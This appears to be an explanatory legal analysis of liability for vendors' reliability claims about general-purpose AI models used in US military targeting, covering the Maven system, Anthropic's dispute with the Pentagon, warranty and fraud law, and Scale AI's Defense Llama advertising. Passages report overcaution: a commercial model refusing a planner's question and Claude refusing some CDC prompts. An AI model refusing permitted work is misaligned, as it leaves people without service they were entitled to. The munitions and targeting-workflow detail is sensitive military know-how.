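# Legal liability for what vendors claim about general-purpose AI models used in military targeting

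## How general-purpose models reach targeting and who makes claims about them

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, learn from broad collections of data, and their makers sell them for many uses. American military staffs now run such models inside the software they use to find, rank and strike targets. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys them partly on the basis of what sellers say they can do. The legal question is who is liable if a seller overstates a model's reliability, meaning how often it performs a stated task correctly under stated conditions, and officers rely on the model in choosing what to strike.

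No court is known to have decided whether a claim about a general-purpose model used in targeting was fraudulent, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other products, some much more relevant than others.

The relevant law is mainly American. The leading developers and the best-documented military buyer are American, as are most of the contracts, sworn statements and court filings that outsiders can use to check a vendor's claims. American law also lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government, which can bring a dispute into open court that in another country might stay between a ministry and its supplier.

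### The steps of a targeting workflow

A targeting workflow is the series of steps by which a military finds, identifies, ranks, approves and strikes a target and then assesses the result. Soldiers often call it the "kill chain". Retired commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* describe AI's part in it as faster analysis, with people still deciding when to strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, sets out the planning at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, roughly as follows:

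1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
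6. Operations staff write the orders that go to the units.

The strike and a damage assessment come after that. The process is slow when people do all of it by hand. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the lead time for air attacks at 72 hours.

Much targeting work is reading and writing, so a language model can be used at several points. It can summarise intelligence reports, answer an analyst's questions about a database, rank candidate targets against a commander's priorities, or draft options for the commander to choose from.

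The public evidence for these four uses is uneven. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It covers the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that American commands use for targeting. Language models appear to let staff question the system in ordinary language and to look for patterns across large amounts of material. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, also described models that help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a sworn declaration of June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed support for planning workflows and report synthesis among Grok's functions, according to *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026).

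The record is thinnest on ranking. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for a strike, but does not attribute it to a language model. Defense One reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets and worked more like an interface connecting other modules. xAI told a federal appeals court in October 2026 that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to the company's brief as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The descriptions of Claude and Grok need not conflict, since they concern different models and "targeting operations" could cover anything from choosing a building to formatting an order. A model with a modest role can still cause harm, since a summary that omits the date of a four-year-old report can mislead an officer as badly as a wrong recommendation.

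Computer vision is a different sort of AI with a narrower job. Engineers train these models, often on military imagery, to find and label objects in drone or satellite pictures. Maven shows each labelled object inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Because the job is narrow, testers can score it, and a buyer can tell what the scores measure. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, cites now-dated figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven's target-recognition tools. The tools correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in falling snow, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time.

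### Why a general-purpose model has no single reliability figure

Nobody can produce an equivalent number for a language model in general, because its performance depends on the task, the wording of the request, the language and quality of the documents, the model version, and the tools and instructions around it in a larger system. Toh and Ayoub warn that language models may misread sarcasm or miss a threat in coded language, particularly outside English. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small example of sensitivity to wording, in which Microsoft's Copilot suggested military uses for language models that were, almost every time, radically different from those ChatGPT had given in an earlier paper. The exercise was informal and used older chatbots. Newer models would do better, but a tester would still have to score them task by task.

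Suppose a model extracts the right location from 98 per cent of reports in English and 90 per cent of reports in Persian, and picks the most recent of several conflicting reports 85 per cent of the time. A seller could advertise any of these figures as the model's accuracy. But an officer working from Persian reports needs the model to get both the location and the date right. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. The seller's three figures are all true, but none of them measures this combined accuracy. The usual way to measure it is operational testing, in which typical military users try a system under realistic conditions.

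Officials have mostly published claims about speed and volume. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. The statement describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" and, on the next page, the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East falling from weeks to hours, which is evidently a different measurement. Stanley also wrote that advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but gave no figure. By September, Stanley was saying that the 13,000 strikes took place over 38 days, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

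None of this measures reliability. If one target assessment in a hundred were wrong, 13,000 targets would include 130 errors, and the speed figures would be the same.

### From developer to operator

A model usually passes through several organizations before an officer uses it. The developer trains it and publishes model documentation: system cards, test results, usage policies and stated limits. An integrator such as Palantir builds it into a military system. A Pentagon buying office writes the contract, and the commands give the system to its operators, who are analysts and planners.

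The chain is sometimes shorter. In May 2026 the Pentagon made deals directly with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). Resellers can make it longer and harder to trace. Toh and Ayoub note that purchases through resellers do not consistently disclose who developed the technology. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found a similar gap in procurement records and press reports on American programmes that use language models in planning and targeting. Some entries did not name a model, so the paper had to infer one from the functions described.

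A claim can change meaning each time it is passed on, even if nobody invents a number. Suppose the developer of a fictional model called Larkspur truthfully reports that it answered 92 per cent of questions correctly on a test built from English news articles. The integrator leaves out the test conditions and advertises "92 per cent accuracy in document analysis" in its brochure. The buying office, summarising the brochure for a general, changes the subject matter and writes that the system analyses intelligence with 92 per cent accuracy. An operator who has heard the number in training then sees a building on Larkspur's list and assumes there is about a nine in ten chance that it is a valid target, treating a score on test questions as a probability about a building.

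Something similar has happened in public, outside any sale. In June 2026 the US Justice Department filed Stanley's declaration to help defend xAI's data-centre turbines against a pollution suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In the passage The Debrief quotes, Stanley credits "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is Maven) with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and calls this a testament to efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model". Fields reported that the chatbot itself enabled the strikes. By October, xAI had claimed in a brief that the military relied on Grok for targeting, citing declarations in the same case.

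Outsiders can't easily tell how much Grok contributed to those 96 hours. After the war had begun, CSIS credited Anthropic with powering Maven's language-model functions up to then. The government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Stanley and xAI may well be right, and both were addressing judges, not a customer. But a future customer could easily read the October sentence as proof of performance, although it doesn't describe how well Grok did the work.

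The integrator can also replace the model that a system runs on. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. He added that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. A buyer can learn little about these replacements from the test results and warnings that Anthropic published for Claude, and neither user preference nor speed is a good guide to whether a model's output is correct.

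Human review is a weaker defence for sellers than it sounds, although they can always point to the person who has to check the output at the end of the chain. Toh and Ayoub describe automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because its output seems more objective than one's own judgement, and argue that time pressure in combat makes it worse. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Inflated reliability claims add to the problem because they give the operator a reason to check less.

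### Five kinds of capability claim

A capability claim is any statement by a seller about what a model can do or how well it does it. The form of the statement matters in law because a slogan and a contract clause create very different duties. The examples below again use the invented Larkspur.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What a dispute would turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | "Larkspur gives commanders decision-grade intelligence in seconds." | Whether the words state a fact that anyone could check. American courts usually treat vague praise as "puffery", on which no reasonable buyer relies. |
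| Demonstration | A salesperson shows Larkspur finding a missile launcher in twelve reports that the seller's own staff picked beforehand. | Whether the seller passed off a staged or planned function as a working one. |
| Benchmark score | "Larkspur scored 92 per cent on a standard document test." | Whether a true number misled the buyer about a different task. |
| Model documentation | "Larkspur rarely invents sources. We have not tested it on Persian." | Whether the stated limits were honest, and whether they reached the buyer. |
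| Contract promise | "Larkspur will extract correct coordinates from at least 98 per cent of the reports in the government's test set." | Whether the system met the number. |

A description in a bid or technical document can become a promise if the contract incorporates that document by reference. Demonstrations are also hard to classify because they often mix what exists with what the company hopes to build. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield and receives courses of action. CSIS says the demonstration showed an illustrative scenario for planned future capabilities. A court would want evidence about whether a viewer would have understood that.

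A developer that disclosed a weakness in its model documentation has a defence. The same disclosure weakens the position of an integrator that read it but left it out of the bid.

### The possible routes to liability

Five bodies of law could reach a false claim of this kind, and different people can invoke each:

- Under contract law, the Pentagon can reject a system that breaks a written promise, demand a repair, end the contract or claim damages.
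- For fraud on the government, the main tool is the False Claims Act, a civil law that makes those who knowingly obtain federal money by false claims pay up to three times the loss, plus penalties.
- Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can pursue deceptive commercial statements, though a classified military purchase is a long way from their usual work.
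- Injured people, whether soldiers, civilians or their families, can try to sue a developer or integrator for negligence or for a defective product.
- Under criminal law, federal prosecutors can charge fraud or false statements to the government, but they have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. If she is right, there may be no reliability standard unless the contract includes one.

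The contracts are often subject to fewer rules than ordinary procurement. Toh and Ayoub describe the Pentagon's growing use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of those rules, including the duty to certify cost and pricing data. That duty covers prices, not performance, but without it a seller makes fewer certified statements that could later be used against it. Technical evidence may also be missing. When the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit reviewed its own AI guidelines in 2022, it found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

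People hit by a strike are less able to seek redress than the buyer. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons does not specify how operators, commanders and commercial developers should share responsibility when such a weapon causes unlawful harm. According to Toh and Ayoub, civilian victims of American military action generally have little recourse beyond an ad hoc system of compensation.

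## Claude in the Maven Smart System: what the sellers said and what the contracts promised

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of a general-purpose model being used in an American targeting workflow. Officials have talked mostly about speed. The plainest public statement about reliability was a warning from Anthropic, which supplied the model.

### What Palantir supplies and what Claude added

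The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir has been the main contractor since. CSIS reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

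The Maven Smart System puts many sources of intelligence on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024. A user selects a target that computer vision has flagged, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people had spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

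Claude was connected to Maven through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which links Maven to language models. CSIS describes several of the platform's tools, based on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another tool helps staff search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

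Most of these tasks involve reading material and answering questions about it. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) describes a larger role for Claude and Maven combined. Klare writes that commanders can use the combination to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. Klare does not say which component does the ranking, so it is unclear how much of it Claude did.

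Anthropic initially had little competition because it was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. Palantir has described its software as "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with many developers' models. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily enable other models in its classified systems. A buyer who took "model-agnostic" to mean that a replacement was ready would have been wrong, even if the description was accurate. In October, after Michael had announced that Maven had moved off Claude, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

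### The speed and staffing claims

CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but it does not give the earlier figure. An opening day is also a poor test of software, because planners prepare for it and the number of strikes depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles are in place. Over the first 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day.

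The claim of a further fivefold gain comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Katrina Manson interviewed for the book *Project Maven*. The official said language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is the most specific public figure for the language models' contribution, but it is hard to use because the combined speed could be fifty times the original or fifteen, and CSIS's summary does not explain which steps were timed.

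The staffing comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment, without naming its author, that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in Operation Iraqi Freedom. Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership only in November 2024, so this result provides little or no evidence about Claude.

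All of these figures measure speed, volume or staffing. The exercise could have measured accuracy too, because its organisers presumably knew which targets were real, but the published passage gives no accuracy score. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no test to support this.

The staffing claim even gives some reason to worry about accuracy. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, staff time per target falls to 1 per cent of what it was. On Cukor's rough figures, analysis took up 3 per cent of the old total. Even if Maven eliminated all data collection, analysis time per target would therefore fall by two thirds. This calculation combines estimates from different settings, so it shouldn't be taken as a measurement. The software may also make analysis quicker without making it worse, but a tester would have to establish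 that, because a headcount can't show it.

The White House made the closest thing to an accuracy claim about the war when it maintained in April 2026 that all of the more than 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones. Klare notes that *The New York Times* and other outlets had reported the destruction of civilian sites, including a girls' school in Minab.

These statements came from officials and a research institute, which matters legally because a company is responsible for its own capability claims. It is responsible for outside praise only if it adopts that praise, for example by quoting the fivefold figure in a bid. In the CSIS account, Palantir itself claimed that Maven's user base had doubled every six months for more than two years. An auditor could check that claim, but the check would show only how many people use the system.

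### What Anthropic said about Claude

Anthropic's pitch was fairly vague. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, models for national security customers, and advertised better handling of classified material, a greater understanding of intelligence and defence documents, and more proficiency in languages important to national security. A tester could compare Claude Gov with the ordinary Claude on each point, so a court might not dismiss all these claims as puffery. But a buyer would struggle to prove that "greater understanding" was false, because Anthropic attached no number to it.

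According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the litigation described below, the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model once it was in use.

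A developer in that position does not find out how often its model makes mistakes in targeting. Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That may be accurate, but the feedback covers only what customers noticed and chose to pass on. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers ran the evaluations before each new model went into use, while Anthropic answered questions and requests. The Pentagon or Palantir probably has the best evidence of Claude's reliability in the field, if anyone collected it.

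From December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails with Michael about the two prohibited uses. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. An email in January attributed the proposed limits to the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

The public version followed on 26 February 2026. Anthropic said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which it defined as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate choosing and attacking targets. The company had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes Amodei as adding that such weapons need guardrails "which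 don't exist today".

The same statement called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, so it was not a warning about Maven as officials describe it, with a person approving each strike. When an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in one operation alarmed the Pentagon, Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

### The "supply chain risk" dispute

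In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth told the company's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to agree.

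On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage sensitive systems. The Iran war began the next day, while Claude was still running in Maven.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 the federal district court in California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain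 risk*, 2026). The August ruling remained in effect.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

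Neither court had to decide whether anyone had exaggerated what Claude could do. According to ABC News, the appeals court majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. That concern is about the model refusing a task or becoming unavailable, rather than how often its answers are correct.

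A model's refusal to answer can break a promise about performance. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A contract that promises correct answers 98 per cent of the time should specify whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

### What a seller's warning does to a later claim

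To win a fraud case, the government has to show roughly that the seller made a false or misleading statement, knew or should be treated as knowing that it was false, and that the statement mattered to the purchase. An honest warning helps the seller on all three points. It gives the buyer more complete information, it is evidence of the seller's good faith, and if the buyer went ahead anyway, the seller can argue that the weakness it warned about was not important to the decision to pay.

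But the protection covers only the subject of the warning. Suppose the developer of Larkspur, the fictional model from the previous section, warns the Pentagon that it is unfit for autonomous weapons. A month later its salesperson says that Larkspur extracts coordinates from Persian reports with 98 per cent accuracy, knowing that the real figure is 80. The warning is no defence, because it did not address accuracy. If the salesperson had instead recommended Larkspur for autonomous weapons, the warning would be the government's best evidence, since it proves that the company knew the model was unfit for that use.

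A warranty claim is simpler in one respect, because the buyer only has to show what the seller promised and that the product fell short, not that the seller knew anything. A warning before the contract is signed narrows the promise, since a buyer can hardly say that the seller promised a use it had just called unsafe, but a later warning does not by itself take back a promise already made. Amodei's emails came after Claude was already in Maven, so they would do little to change any earlier promise about it. The usage limits had been in place all along and would do more to narrow what was promised.

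Anthropic's usage policy bars certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A buyer might argue that Anthropic therefore represented Claude as ready for every use it allowed, including intelligence analysis. This argument seems weak on its own, because Anthropic can allow a use without promising that Claude will work for it. It would be stronger if Anthropic's sales staff had also recommended the particular use.

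Anthropic's warning concerned frontier systems in general, so the Pentagon would find it hard to argue that nobody had raised the problem, even for purchases from Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Their silence would not normally be fraud unless they had a duty to speak or had told only part of the truth. But a rival's warning does not excuse a vendor's specific false statement. The seller of a newer model could fairly reply that the February warning is out of date, but it would then need tests to show that its model is better.

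Liability law gives vendors a reason to disclose weaknesses, but the dispute may have made them less willing to do so. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, objected to blacklisting a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Pentagon's official reasons for excluding Anthropic were its restrictions and its conduct in the negotiations, not its admission of a technical limit. But Anthropic had cited that limit to justify one of the restrictions, so the distinction may not reassure other vendors much.

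### How a contract decides which claims count

American judges interpreting federal contracts often borrow from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted. The code doesn't fit software licences perfectly, but its main ideas are a good guide to how a dispute would go.

The express warranty is the most useful of these for a buyer. A seller creates one when a factual statement or promise about the product, a description of it, or a sample becomes part of the bargain. The contract doesn't have to use the word "warranty". Suppose the Pentagon licenses Larkspur for $4 million a year. Before the sale, it watched a demonstration and read a brochure claiming "92 per cent accuracy in document analysis". The contract requires Larkspur to extract correct coordinates from 98 per cent of the reports in a government test set. The demonstration, the brochure's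 claim and the contract's requirement could all in principle be express warranties. The rest of the contract determines which of them a court would enforce.

An "as is" clause removes implied warranties, the promises the law adds when the parties are silent. One such promise is that the product will suit the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller knew of that purpose and the buyer relied on the seller's judgement. The clause generally does not cancel an express promise in the same document, so the 98 per cent requirement would still apply.

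An entire-agreement clause, which makes the signed document the whole deal, is more dangerous to a buyer who relied on the sales material, because it usually keeps the demonstration and the brochure out of a warranty claim. The Pentagon can avoid this by writing the seller's bid into the contract, or by making the number it cares about a contract requirement with a test.

A liability cap limits how much a successful claim can recover. If the Larkspur contract caps damages at one year's fees, or $4 million, and a wrong coordinate leads to $60 million of destruction, the Pentagon can recover at most $4 million from the vendor for breach. Many software contracts also exclude consequential damages, which are losses that result from a product's failure, beyond the cost of the product itself.

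Liability for fraud is harder to avoid by contract. A standard entire-agreement clause often fails to block a claim that the buyer signed because of lies, and a vendor and a buying office cannot contract out of the False Claims Act. The excluded brochure could therefore be used as evidence of fraud. If a court found that the vendor had knowingly lied and that Larkspur was worthless to the government, the loss might be the $4 million fee, and the vendor could owe triple that, $12 million, plus penalties.

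Federal law encourages agencies to buy commercial products, and these purchases start from different contract terms. The government's standard commercial clause has long included a warranty that an item is merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. The clause has also excluded consequential damages for defects in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Contracting officers can adjust these terms to match commercial practice, and agencies generally accept a vendor's usual software licence where federal law allows.

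A warranty of that kind depends heavily on how the contract describes the purpose. If the contract says that the model will extract coordinates for strike planning, the Pentagon has a specific promise to enforce. When the department announced the May 2026 agreements, it said the aims were to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". If the contracts use similar language, a court would be unlikely to find even a very bad model unfit for the purpose.

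"Other transaction" agreements don't automatically include the standard warranty, so the parties have to negotiate any promises they want. Anthropic described its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, as a prototype deal of this type. The buyer of a prototype is partly paying to find out whether it works, so the seller has a good reason to promise effort instead of results. The Pentagon can still ask for an accuracy threshold before it pays for the next stage.

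The chain of contracts also complicates liability. The Pentagon's contract for Maven is with Palantir, and Claude reached the system through Palantir's arrangement with Anthropic. A buyer can normally bring a warranty claim only against the other party to its contract. If an integrator promised the Pentagon 98 per cent accuracy but took the model "as is" from its developer, the integrator would have to pay for the shortfall. It would be useful to know whether Palantir made such a promise.

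### What is public about the 2026 agreements

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, as Anthropic's relationship with the department was collapsing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces some of the language. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. It may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes some of the rules that this second clause depends on. Both clauses restrict how the Pentagon may use the system, without promising how well it will work.

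OpenAI's statements about safeguards are more interesting for liability. The company says that it deploys its models only through the cloud, which keeps them off devices in the field, and runs its own safety software. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, a specific claim about capability that evidence could prove false. In a longer extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, the company argues that its approach protects better than that of laboratories that rely mainly on usage policies. Amodei evidently disagreed. An internal memo called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater"; the news site The Information published the memo in March, and the government later submitted it to the California court.

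On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, though some early reports counted seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover classified networks for information up to the secret level and for more tightly restricted material. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond a standard of "lawful operational use". She also noted that neither the department nor the companies had made the agreements public, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

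| Agreement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's Maven contract | A ceiling above $1 billion; Palantir's ownership of the platform | Any accuracy requirement, warranty or liability cap |
| Claude's supply through Palantir | The main usage limits, from court papers | Any warranty, and how the two companies divide liability |
| Anthropic's July 2025 agreement | Its length and maximum value | Any performance threshold or remedy |
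| OpenAI's February 2026 agreement | The use clauses and the deployment method | The full text, including any accuracy promise |
| The May 2026 agreements | The companies, the networks and the "lawful operational use" standard | Nearly everything else |

Some of the terms missing from the public record may not exist. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret contract contains an accuracy threshold.

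Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and for any differences between them. Several of her other questions were about accuracy, including whether the Pentagon uses AI in selecting targets, how it validates AI-generated targeting information, and what tests it runs to compare different companies' models on the same task. She asked for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form where possible.

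Warren also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The larger developers publish test results that an outsider could compare with a sales claim, if the claim became public. Outsiders had no Reflection model to test, so at first only people inside the department could have checked what the company told the Pentagon.

The letter did not ask specifically about warranties, disclaimers or liability caps. The full contracts would show what they say about these terms, and whether the Pentagon is entitled to a refund if a model does not perform as its seller said.

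## Defense Llama and vendor fact sheets: how sales material shapes a buyer's trust

The Maven contracts are secret, so outsiders can't compare what the sellers promised with what the models did. Defense Llama is easier to examine because its maker's advertising showed the model answering a question about bombs, and weapons experts could check the answer.

### The bomb advertisement

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI tools for government, launched Defense Llama on 4 November 2024. The model was an adapted version of Meta's free Llama 3, offered only through Donovan, Scale's platform for government users. Llama's terms had barred military use, but Meta announced the same day that it was opening its models to national security work. Scale's launch post, *Defense Llama* (2024), listed planning military operations among the model's uses. It said that training on military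 doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy enabled the model to give "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses".

Defense Llama's web page showed a sample exchange in which a user asked which JDAMs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. (A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one.) The answer suggested three guided bombs of between 500 and 2,000 pounds, including the 2,000-pound GBU-31(V)1, which it called "an excellent choice" (quoted in Keegan, *Military chatbot powered by Meta AI is pitched as a friendly airstrike*).

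The Intercept (2024) asked munitions and targeting experts about the exchange, and all of them thought the answer was so flawed that it was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found that the answer gave the wrong version of a warhead and recommended a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States does not have.

The experts objected to the question as much as the answer. Ball pointed out that by insisting on a JDAM and on destroying the building, the user had already excluded the weapons the military generally uses to limit collateral damage. The user also hadn't said what the building was or where it stood. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that a targeting unit would laugh at anyone who proposed choosing weapons this way. The model in the advertisement answered a question that a trained weaponeer would have sent back.

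Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed product. After The Intercept asked for comment, Scale added a small caption under the image that read "for demo purposes only".

This reply is partly persuasive, because nobody has shown publicly that Defense Llama produced the text, and a copywriter could have written it. The errors are therefore weak evidence of how well the product worked. But if the example did not represent the product, it gave buyers no reason to believe the word "accurate" in the launch post.

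No court is known to have considered the advertisement. "Accurate, meaningful, and relevant" specifies no task or number, so an American judge might well treat it as puffery. The sample answer carries more legal risk because it contains checkable statements about bombs, and a reader could take it for real output. A buyer would still have to show that it affected the purchase. The Pentagon employs weaponeers who would have spotted the mistakes, but the contracting officer who signs the deal might not. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions specialist, similarly warned that a non-specialist user would be less likely to question the wrong technical data. The caption helps Scale only with people who saw the page after the company added it.

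### Answering more often and sounding more confident

DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) describes a live demonstration that Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, gave a reporter on launch day. He asked two models side by side which munition a planner should use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama produced a long answer that included factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. The other, an unnamed commercial model, returned an apology and a statement that the question was outside its scope.

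The comparison showed only that one model would answer and the other would not. The live answer sounds better than the one in the advertisement, but a reporter watching had no way to tell whether the advice was right.

Tadross said Scale trained its model to refuse less because officers using ordinary models on classified networks kept running into refusals, such as advice to seek a diplomatic solution. Scale also taught the model to write in the style of the intelligence agencies because, in Tadross's words, a chatty, social-media tone "doesn't instill a lot of confidence in its response". Both changes make sense for a military tool, but neither makes an answer more likely to be correct, and a professional tone may make a wrong answer easier to believe.

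The Pentagon has also sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected this wording, and that the final agreement leaves it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. A refusal rate is a poor substitute for an accuracy requirement because a model could meet it while answering every question wrongly.

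### What became of the product

By February 2026 Scale AI had renamed its product page *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*. The models are still based on Llama 3. The bomb question no longer appears, but Scale still promises "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses". Under the heading "Target Analysis", the page describes working out how an adversary might attack an American base, rather than analysing targets for an American strike.

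Scale also says on the page that it tests these models on its own Pentagon-specific benchmarks to check that they understand the subject and government terminology, but the page gives no scores. Carahsoft, a reseller, still listed a "Defense Llama Datasheet" in April 2026, but it is unclear whether any command uses the 2024 model.

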